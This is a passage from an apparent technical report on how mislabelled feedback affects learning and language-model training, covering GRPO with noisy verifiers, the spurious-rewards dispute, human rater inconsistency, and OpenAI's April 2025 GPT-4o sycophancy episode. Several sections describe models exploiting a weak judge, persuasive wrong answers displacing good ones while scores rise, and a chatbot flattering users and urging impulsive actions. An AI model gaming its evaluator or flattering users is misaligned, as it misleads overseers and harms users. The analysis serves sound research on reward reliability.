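The reversal starts by chance but becomes permanent because the learner stops collecting labels for A. This can happen even when J is 1.

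The learner's bias is toward underrating options, because it keeps picking an option it overrates and discovers the error, but avoids one it underrates. Early on, labeling a good outcome bad is therefore more harmful than labeling a bad outcome good. With α = 0.4 and β = 0, the first two labels rule out A with probability 0.21. Exchanging the two rates lowers the probability to 0.14, although J is 0.6 in both cases.

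The usual remedy is to keep trying options that look inferior. If the learner picks at random on one turn in ten, both options keep receiving labels indefinitely, and with constant error rates the sign of J again determines their order. The drawback is that the learner picks the lower-ranked option on about one turn in twenty.

### Training on passes and fails

Language models face a similar problem in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a common way to train them on mathematics and programming. The model writes answers, an automatic checker passes or fails each one, and training makes answers like the passing ones more likely. The checker may compare an answer with a key or run a program on tests. Either method can mislabel an answer. For example, a correct program may be labeled "bad" because a test is faulty, and a wrong program may be labeled "good" because no test covers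 its bug.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether such errors only slow the model's learning or can also reverse it. They analyse group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that repeats four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
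4. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

If two answers in a group of eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass then counts as +1.7 and each fail as −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every answer counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Now let x be the share of bad answers among those the model writes for a given problem. A good answer passes with probability 1 − α and a bad one with probability β, so their average rewards differ by J. The third step divides this difference by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad and colleagues show that, for small training steps, x then changes at the rate

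dx/dt = −η × (J/σ) × x²(1 − x)²,

where η is the learning rate. The factor x(1 − x) appears twice. It comes in once because the method needs both good and bad answers to compare, and once because the same push moves a share less when it is close to 0 or 1.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way x moves. If J is positive, bad answers die out. If J is zero, x stays constant in this equation, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. The boundary is the same as for a counting learner, but the consequences of a negative J are worse. Someone who discovers that a counting learner's labels were inverted can reverse its list. A model trained with a negative J has largely stopped writing good answers, and correct labels would bring them back only slowly. With a perfect checker, x moves about 130 times more slowly at 99% bad answers than at 50%. At exactly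 100% it doesn't move at all, because the model never writes a good answer for the checker to reward.

### Speed and end point

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They treated the unit-test results as the true labels and flipped them at random to produce chosen error rates. The table shows how often the model solved a validation problem on the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model did so about 12.8% of the time.

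| J | α | β | Solved at first attempt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The model improved whenever J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was −0.1. This experiment produced an inversion, unlike the flipping experiments in earlier sections, which did not reach a negative J.

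The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. When about 87% of answers are bad and no bad answer can pass, passes are rare and each one counts for more after normalisation. At that point the equation gives a speed more than twice as high for missed "good" labels as for false ones. Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict a better result for the case without missed "good" labels, which did worse.

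They also claim that while J is positive, errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. At J = 0.5, for example, they expect it to need roughly twice as many steps. (The paper gives the ratio of noisy to clean speed as proportional to 1/J, but this must be a mistake for J, since the speed in the equation grows with J.) The experiment doesn't settle the claim, because the noisy runs were still well behind the clean one when they stopped, and the paper takes no position on where they would have ended.

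Even in theory, a checker that fails some good answers can make learning much slower. With a perfect checker, the share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If the checker misses any good answers, the share falls in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the remaining bad answers to a tenth then takes ten times as many steps in total, compared with about three times for a perfect checker. This is because, once nearly all answers are good, a perfect checker fails only the rare bad one, so that failure has a large effect. When the checker also fails some good answers, those failures dilute the effect of the bad one.

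The end point can also change if developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version, as they often do. Rad and colleagues show that x then settles between 0 and 1, where the effects of the rewards and the penalty balance. It settles below its original value if J is positive and above it if J is negative. A smaller positive J weakens the effect of the rewards, so the model improves less before it settles. The claim about end points holds only without the penalty, which the team switched off in its experiments.

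### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Other experiments have found smaller losses from random flips. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the larger Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and measured its score on 90 others. The score is the average share of tests passed, with a small deduction for answers in the wrong format. In their main runs, they randomly chose a share of the groups of answers and reversed every test result in those groups.

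The clean runs scored 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within 1 percentage point of that, and at 30% it was 2.0 points lower. These figures are uncertain because each setting had only three to six runs. At 20%, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. From 40%, the score dropped sharply.

Reversing every reward in a group also reverses every normalised reward, so if a share f of groups is reversed, the average training signal is 1 − 2f times the clean one. That leaves 60% of the signal at f = 0.2, 40% at 0.3 and 20% at 0.4, which helps to explain the tolerance. Errors that affect answers separately can also scramble the order within a group. In the comparison at a 10% error rate, the best score averaged 0.891 with whole groups reversed, 0.864 with single answers reversed and 0.854 with single test results reversed. The last two averages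 come from only two runs each, but they suggest that the main experiment used one of the milder kinds of error.

These results fit the idea that errors mainly slow the model down. At a 40% error rate, the model solved 75.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with about 81% for clean runs, but it matched the clean runs when allowed 16 attempts, so it could still write good answers, though less reliably. The training set was small, and the model saw each problem repeatedly with newly drawn errors, so a correct reward on one pass could offset a wrong one on the pass before. Plesner and colleagues note that they did not test a checker that makes the same mistake every time.

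### Errors that stay the same

A real test suite makes the same mistake every time, because if no test covers a bug, every program with that bug passes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect in an experiment, registering the main analyses before the data existed. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 Python tasks for 400 steps, rewarding one with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with a separate set of about a hundred. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and scored both copies on new tasks with the larger set.

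The copy trained on the larger set finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. But the false passes clustered on tasks that an audit had flagged as leaky before training. Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes and found that about 48% were programs with real bugs. The rest were not confirmed as wrong. Buggy code also made up 45% and 63% of the false passes from two other small models.

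The share of false passes did not grow during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang found no sign that the models had learned to exploit the tests, and concludes that the rewards selected mistakes the models already made.

The swap condition gives a likely reason. If a wrong program and a correct one both always pass the tests, their observed good rates are both 1, so the rewards don't push the model from either program toward the other. For the wrong program to earn a higher average reward, the tests would also have to fail some correct programs.

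In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, training favours the one that was most common at the start until it crowds out the others. A wrong program that always passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so it could crowd out correct programs if the model initially produced it more often. Zhang did not see this happen, but 400 steps with small models may be too few to show it. Zhang also describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false passes led to outcomes ranging from an early plateau to collapse. The outcome depended on the pattern of errors, not on their overall rate.

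### The spurious-rewards dispute

Some results seem to contradict the sign condition. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with deliberately bad rewards. In one version, they kept only problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded answers that matched it. Correct answers therefore never earned a reward, so α was 1 and J was negative. In another version, every answer had a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content, so J was zero.

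Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of problems. Training with correct rewards raised this by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding answers by coin flip by 21.4, and rewarding any answer in the required format by 13.8.

The model's behavior before training explains most of this result. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and 61% of those answers were right, compared with only 28% of the others. Training with the bad rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, another company's model, from 36.8% to 15.2%. Bad rewards generally didn't improve the Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes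 made them worse.

One of the OLMo models, by contrast, wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right less often with code than without. Rewarding wrong answers lowered its score. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no code, its score rose by 5.5 points. This second reward also discouraged the model from writing code, which had been hurting its performance.

GRPO limits, or *clips*, how much the probability of an answer may change in one update. Shao and colleagues show that, even when rewards are random, clipping leaves a net push towards whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed it, the steady gains from random rewards disappeared, and performance in separate runs rose or fell by chance. This is compatible with the equation for x, which omits clipping because its effect is small when training steps are small. At J = 0, the main term vanishes,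 so a small effect can decide the direction. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's answers are.

Shao and colleagues suggest two other causes when wrong answers are rewarded. Many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reward still reinforces mostly sound reasoning. An answer must also be complete and readable to match a label, so the reward partly reinforces format. Neither cause requires the model to learn correct answers from wrong labels.

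In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the result itself. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. These had usually been marked wrong because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking software didn't recognise an equivalent form. They then checked the whole set more fully and removed 16.4% of it. A model trained on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers scored 8.5% to 10% lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for format. Compared with the untrained model, it was at best slightly better with one attempt per problem, and up to 6.1% worse with several.

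Zhu and Kang also report that random labels made the model 6.7% to 27.8% worse than it was before training. This doesn't directly contradict the coin-flip result from Shao and colleagues, who rewarded half of all answers. Zhu and Kang replaced the answer key with random numbers, so hardly any answer could earn a reward.

The model itself produced the wrong answers in the shared data set. During training, it earned 149% more reward on them than on correct answers because it was already inclined to give them, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Shao and colleagues emphasise useful habits that training can bring out, but this experiment shows that training can also entrench bad ones.

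The apparent benefit of the bad rewards also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in this and similar papers with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. A starting score that is too low makes any later gain look larger. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the model is so sensitive to wording that even a meaningless prompt can raise its score. Memorised test problems may also contribute. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contaminated data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that bad rewards activate memorised answers in Qwen models. In the original experiments, rewarding wrong answers and rewarding by coin flip each added about 10 points on a 2024 mathematics competition. On the 2025 competition, which took place after the model's training data ended, all the substitutes for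 correct rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The two teams now agree more than their papers' titles suggest. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". A higher test score is therefore weak evidence that a model's labels had a positive J, because the model may only have changed how it answers.

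The evidence that label quality matters is stronger for programming and mathematics with lasting errors. When Zhu and Kang replaced a growing share of correct answers with wrong ones, the loss in performance grew steadily, from 1.5% with a tenth of the answers wrong to 9.8% with all of them wrong. With half the answers wrong, none of five modified training methods recovered the loss, including a reward correction by Cai and colleagues that was given the true error rates. Zhu and Kang also corrected 600 examples from a database-query task, 62% of which had contained human errors that were neither random nor invented for the experiment. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracies 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones.

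### How J can drift

The error rates α and β are averages over the answers the model currently writes. They change as training changes those answers, even if the judge treats each kind of answer as before.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of good answers, 10% of plainly bad ones and 95% of bad but persuasive ones. At first, 50% of the model's answers are good, 47.5% are plainly bad and 2.5% are bad but persuasive. In each later round, the model writes each kind of answer in proportion to the passes it earned in the previous round. This rule is simpler than GRPO.

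| Round | Good | Persuasive but bad | Judge's pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 47% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 85% | 5% | 74% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 92% | 6% | 80% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 78% | 22% | 83% | −0.15 |
| 20 | 39% | 61% | 89% | −0.15 |
| 30 | 10% | 90% | 93% | −0.15 |

In the first two rounds, the plainly bad answers disappear and the model improves. But nearly all the remaining bad answers are then persuasive ones, which raises β from 0.14 to 0.80 and lowers J to zero. From then on, persuasive answers displace good ones. The judge's pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that figure will think the model is steadily improving. An audit before training would have found a J of 0.66, well above zero.

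Although they were too rare to affect the average, the persuasive answers met the swap condition from the start, with an observed good rate of 0.95 against 0.80 for good answers. The false passes in Zhang's experiment, by contrast, could at most tie with correct programs if correct programs always passed.

Plesner and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they replaced the test results with predictions from another language model, which acted as a judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's true score reached 0.871 and stayed near it. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges passed more than 90% of correct answers, so α was low, but a smaller share of the answers passed by the 4-billion-parameter judge were correct.

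The team did only one run with each judge, and the rewards and true scores came from different sets of problems. It therefore describes the pattern as consistent with a model exploiting its judge, but does not claim to have shown this. It also did not test the two judges on the same answers, so it could not separate the quality of each judge from the quality of the answers being judged.

J can drift without any persuasion. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the fall at J = −0.1 was steeper than their equation predicts. They suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero. Some of those answers would have been good, so α would have risen and J would have fallen further. Their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment, so it allows for changing error rates, but all their experiments kept the rates of the added errors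 fixed.

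## How wrong human labels are, and what the errors do

In most of the experiments in the last section, a program marked the answers, so researchers could check its verdicts against better tests or a corrected answer key. Comparisons of chatbot answers rarely have a key, so researchers usually estimate how often human raters err from disagreement, either between two raters or between one rater's judgements on different occasions. Neither kind of disagreement directly measures α, β or the flip rate ε.

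### Where the 20–40% comes from

Preference data is often said to contain 20–40% noisy labels. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives this figure in its abstract and defines a noisy label as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's verdict. The paper supports the figure with ten rates from earlier papers, but only one is for human raters. The other nine are for AI judges and reward models, which are usually compared against human labels, so any disagreement with the human raters is counted as the machine's error.

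Gao and colleagues attribute an error rate of 19–37% to crowd workers. The figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which collected human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Two human judges agreed on 81% of votes with ties left out and 63% with ties included, so they disagreed on 19% and 37%. The study compared the judges with each other, not with an answer key, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error.

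Converting a disagreement rate into an error rate requires assumptions. If every pair has a clearly better answer and two raters err independently with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 19% then means that each rater errs about 11% of the time. But raters can also disagree without making errors. In the running example, error-free judges pick A over B 73% of the time, so two of them disagree 39% of the time. And when both raters make the same mistake, they agree, so the disagreement rate doesn't reflect the error. A disagreement rate of 19% is therefore compatible with no errors, an error rate of 11%, or a much higher one.

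Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank cite an analysis of two chatbot datasets that tries to make that distinction. Its figures suggest that roughly 8% of examples contain plain mistakes.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking raters the same question more than once avoids the problem of differing tastes, because each rater's answers are compared only with their own. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to chatbot ratings, starting from survey research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. Later work in psychology found that people often form a preference only when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind.

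Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both patterns in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot answers. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had scored nearly identical material twice. In 136 of these (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Forty-four of the 136 were exact repeats, and their scores differed by an average of 35 points. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 involved content that gave people nothing to have a preference about, and 14 involved content people could reasonably judge in more than one way, such as a neutral reply to a question about whether a celebrity is a good role model.

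The paper also reports a higher figure, that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. This appears to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, which Ghafouri and colleagues selected for having similar prompts. In that pool, the rate of conflict is between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If the figure measured unstable judgement, it ought to fall as the prompts become more alike. PRISM participants score several models' answers to the same prompt, so many of these pairs probably contain different answers, which may well deserve different scores. The 20% figure is more credible, but a shift of 15 points reverses a ranking only if the competing answer's score is close.

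### Filtering out inconsistent raters

The best-known result in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper is that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater an inconsistency score and split the raters at the median. They then repeatedly drew panels of five raters for each prompt, from the whole group and from each half, and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

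The 18.6% figure is hard to reproduce. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that the majority label changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. If the simulation included all 150 prompts, those are 11.3% and 7.3% of them. Together they make 18.7%, so the reported figure may combine both filters. In that case, removing inconsistent raters alone changed about one label in nine.

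The inconsistency score is a bigger problem. No one in this dataset rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores on different prompts about the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of those scores by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random, and they treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. But Li and colleagues wrote the prompts on each theme to cover the whole range from benign to dangerous. A rater who scores a mild question about self-harm at 10 and a dangerous one at 90 will tend to have a high ratio, while one who scores both at 90 will have a low ratio and count as more consistent. The ratio therefore depends partly on whether a person reacts to the topic or to the particular request.

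This could also explain why the more consistent raters gave scores averaging 13 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. People who find any mention of a sensitive topic harmful may be both stricter and, by this measure, more consistent. The data don't show which group is closer to the truth.

Most of the prompts were also borderline. Li and colleagues deliberately over-sampled the middle of the range, with 64% of their target mix at the three central harm levels out of eleven. Suppose half the raters are strict and half are lenient, and 60% of the strict raters and 36% of the lenient ones score a prompt above 50. Overall, 48% do, so the majority verdict is "not harmful". Removing the lenient half changes it to "harmful", even though no rater has made an error. For such a prompt, two panels of five drawn from the same full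 group would disagree about half the time anyway. Repeating the draws averages out some of this variation, but the paper gives no baseline for how many labels change between two samples from the same group. The result does show that the choice of raters matters for borderline prompts.

Li and colleagues instead interpret the disagreement in these data as evidence of differing values that safety systems should respect. They found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, and that more educated people gave lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variance, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for the content of the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that traits hardly predict who is inconsistent, so screening raters by background can't solve the problem.

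### Adding errors on purpose

Nobody knows the true error rate of human comparisons, so several teams have taken labels they treat as correct and corrupted a known share of them. Gao and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for chatbot dialogue. They took the "true" labels from a large reward model and trained a smaller language model with DPO on corrupted versions of them. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

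In one study, raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower the win rate by up to 30 points, but only above 40% noise. Below 30%, the same increase lowered it by less than 10 points. The factor 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped, accounts for this pattern. Going from 10% to 20% flipped labels lowers the factor from 0.8 to 0.6, and compensating takes less than twice as many labels. Going from 40% to 45% halves it from 0.2 to 0.1, and compensating takes four times as many. At 50% the factor is zero. The trained model still beat its starting point more than half the time at 45% noise, but did slightly worse than its starting point when the labels were completely random.

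Experimenters define the noise rate differently. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced a share of the labels with random ones, which are often right by chance. With two possible labels, randomising half the labels in a dataset flips about a quarter of them. Their labels had seven levels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better", so a random label reverses a preference three times in seven and turns it into a tie one time in seven. They trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on these labels and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is meant to be clearly better.

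| Labels randomised | Share flipped, if labels had two values | Share reversed, with seven levels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 25% | 21.4% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 32.1% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 50% | 42.9% | 0.532 |

With either kind of label, the signal is the probability of a right label minus the probability of a reversed one. It equals one minus the share of labels randomised. When three-quarters of the labels are random, the signal is still 0.25, and most of the drop in the score comes in the last step, when the signal falls to zero. The signal never becomes negative, so this experiment, like the one by Gao and colleagues, can't produce an inversion. The scores for parts of the benchmark are less orderly. On reasoning problems, the model scored 0.619 with half the labels random and 0.668 with all of them random,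 so small differences between rows are weak evidence.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic noise, which moved each affected label up or down by one level with equal probability. It did almost no harm, even when it affected every label. A slight preference could become a tie or a stronger preference, but never a preference for the other answer, and on average the shifts roughly cancelled out. The result shows that a reward model can tolerate random imprecision about the strength of a preference, but it doesn't show what happens when raters consistently lean towards one kind of answer.

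Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a bound on the damage from random flips for DPO and related methods. They assume that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each correct choice, and that training stops early. The fraction of wrong choices on new examples then stays close to zero as long as

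ε ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N),

where N is the number of training examples, γ measures how tight the clusters are and C is a constant. With more data, the tolerable flip rate approaches one half. With looser clusters, it is lower, and the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors. This is the 1/J² rule again, with an extra penalty for options that are hard to tell apart.

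At a flip rate of ε = ½, the model is wrong half the time, and the error curve is close to a straight line there. Swapping all the labels in this setting should simply reverse what the model learns, so a flip rate of 0.6 should produce as many wrong choices as 0.4 produces right ones, but Im and Li tested rates only up to one half. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to recognise statements that express particular attitudes. Accuracy stayed high up to a larger flip rate when an attitude's two sides were well separated in the model's representations than when they were closer together. Im and Li chose these statements partly because HH-RLHF, a popular set of human comparisons, already contains an estimated 25–30% noise.

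Im and Li expect their theorem to hold for unequal flip probabilities if one uses their average. Using the average is safe only if the flips don't depend on the content, because errors that depend on the option can reverse a ranking even when the average error rate is moderate.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) asks how much a chatbot can gain from a reward model trained on M comparisons. Its theory treats the task as picking the best of many random draws using limited information. The predicted gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where K limits how far training may move the chatbot from its original behaviour. In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the true scores, and smaller reward models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons.

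In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones, but the same curve still described how the gains grew with more data. For the smallest reward model, the fit (R²) fell only from 0.992 to 0.951. A high R² doesn't show that the gains were as large as with clean labels, though, and in the theory, noise can lower the gain guaranteed for a given M.

The altered labels were also mild. Aouad and colleagues drew them from the Bradley–Terry model, so the preference often flipped when two answers had nearly equal scores and rarely when their scores were far apart. The better answer in every pair was still more likely to win. In this report's terms, these are close calls, not label errors, and a Bradley–Terry learner with enough data would recover the true scores from them.

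### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that aimed to please the user with flattery, but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. An earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

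OpenAI's longer account, which Willison (2025) compared to a good outage postmortem, says that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (main passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This suggests that good answers get few thumbs-downs, but it doesn't show how many poor answers get a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI, the changes also weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

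Whether the ratings were wrong depends on what they were meant to measure. When a user presses thumbs-up because they enjoyed a flattering answer, the label is correct if the target is enjoyment, but it is a false "good" label if the target is whether the answer serves the user well. By the second measure, flattering answers have a higher false-good rate than frank ones, and a difference like this can rank a worse answer first.

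The weighting mattered as well. Suppose a flattering answer loses one point on the primary signal and gains two from the thumbs data. Training will discourage flattery if the thumbs data make up less than a third of the total weight, and encourage it if they make up more. Raising their weight from 30% to 40% would therefore reverse the model's behaviour even if the labels stayed the same. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, but its statement that the primary signal lost influence fits this explanation.

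OpenAI also changed other things in the same update, including how the model used memory and newer data. It initially concluded that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so it supports the claim that the ratings contributed, but not that they were the only cause.

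The tests before the launch shared some of the same weakness. According to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI asked its testers to focus on tone and style and did not tell them to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it after ordinary users responded well to it in trials. If users tend to reward flattery, their approval can't show whether training on their ratings has gone wrong.

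### Noise or bias

The GPT-4o case bears on an older dispute about human feedback. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback will learn the errors too. He concluded that a system that perfectly learned and maximised the rewards people give would kill them.

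One reply is that neural networks cope well with wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image. The networks still classified over 90% of test images correctly, even though the great majority of their training labels were wrong, so a modest rate of human error seems harmless.

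The networks could learn because the correct digit was still the most common label, even though about 89% of the labels were wrong. There are ten digits, so about ten of the 100 random labels for each image were right by chance. Adding the one correct label gave the correct digit about 11 of the 101 labels, while each wrong digit had about 10. This difference is only about one percentage point, but Rolnick and colleagues had enough images for the networks to detect it. The networks still learned when the researchers skewed the errors towards easily confused digits.

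Random flips are the wrong test of Yudkowsky's claim, because they have no pattern for a network to learn. The network can reproduce a random error only by memorising that example, which doesn't help it predict the label of a new one. When errors are regular, the network can learn the pattern from some examples and apply it to others.

Suppose a fifth of all pairs contain a flattering answer, which is always the worse one, and raters always choose it. The overall error rate is 20%. If a random 20% of labels were wrong instead, the better answer in each pair would still win most of its comparisons, and more labels would make this clearer. But when raters always choose flattery, every label on the affected pairs is wrong, and more labels only reinforce the higher score the network gives to flattering answers.

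Ghafouri and colleagues' data contain a small example of each kind of error. They picked out three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words.

| Pair | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 | Average harm scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 5% | 6.2 and 6.2 | 0 |
| Security research | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear reactor | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 | 14.9 |

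Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on the last two pairs. On the security pair, their differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. On the reactor pair, the differences mostly went one way, and a version that mentioned ignoring alarms scored 15 points higher than one that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even if the individual differences had a standard deviation of 40 points, the average over 91 raters would have a standard error of only about four. A reward model trained on such scores could learn to react to the wording. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and one of the reactor requests may really be worse.

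None of the injected errors described above favoured a particular kind of answer. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters and its type doesn't, but they compared only three types, all of which ignore everything about an answer except its quality. A better test would compare random flips with the errors of raters who consistently prefer, say, longer answers, at the same overall error rate.

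The evidence on regular errors is mixed. The human mistakes that Zhu and Kang corrected and the weak judge that Plesner and colleagues tried seem to have done harm, while the leaky tests in Zhang's experiment had very little effect. Regular errors invert a ranking only if they meet the swap condition. Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on what a very capable system would do with a slightly wrong target, which experiments with labels can't settle.

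## Whether a learner can tell that its labels are inverted

A developer who has only each option's observed good rate cannot tell whether the ranking is inverted. Any set of observed good rates fits two accounts that rank the options in opposite orders, one with a positive J and one with a negative J of the same size. The developer needs knowledge from outside the labels to choose between them.

### The mirror result

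Take an option with true good rate q and error rates α and β, and replace q by 1 − q, α by 1 − β, and β by 1 − α. The observed good rate, g = (1 − α)q + β(1 − q), becomes

β(1 − q) + (1 − α)q,

which is the same sum with its terms in the other order. The signal strength becomes 1 − (1 − β) − (1 − α) = −J. In effect, the replacement swaps the words "good" and "bad" in the truth but leaves the record alone, so every correct label becomes an error and every error becomes correct. The table applies it to the running pair.

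| | First account | Mirror account |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.7 |
| J | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A: true rate, observed rate | 0.8, 0.60 | 0.2, 0.60 |
| B: true rate, observed rate | 0.6, 0.50 | 0.4, 0.50 |
| Better option | A | B |

A learner cannot tell from good and bad labels alone whether they are inverted, even with a million of them. If each option's true chance of being good is replaced by one minus that chance, and the error rate ε by 1 − ε, every possible record of labels keeps the same probability. Comparison labels have the same problem. If p is the true probability that one option beats another, replacing p by 1 − p and ε by 1 − ε leaves the observed win rate unchanged. The problem is worse if error rates can differ between options, because the learner can then make the replacement for option A but not for option B and still fit the labels equally well.

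### What several raters add

When several people label the same items, a learner can also use how often they agree. Suppose that two raters err independently, equally often on good and bad items, and are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = ½ + ½(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Each factor 2p − 1 is that rater's J. Two raters are too few to determine each one's accuracy, because their agreement rate gives only the product of their J values. If they agree 68% of the time, each may be right 80% of the time, or one may always be right and the other right 68% of the time.

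A third rater separates the factors. Let C₁₂ be twice the agreement rate of raters 1 and 2, minus one, so that C₁₂ = J₁J₂. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, use the fact that

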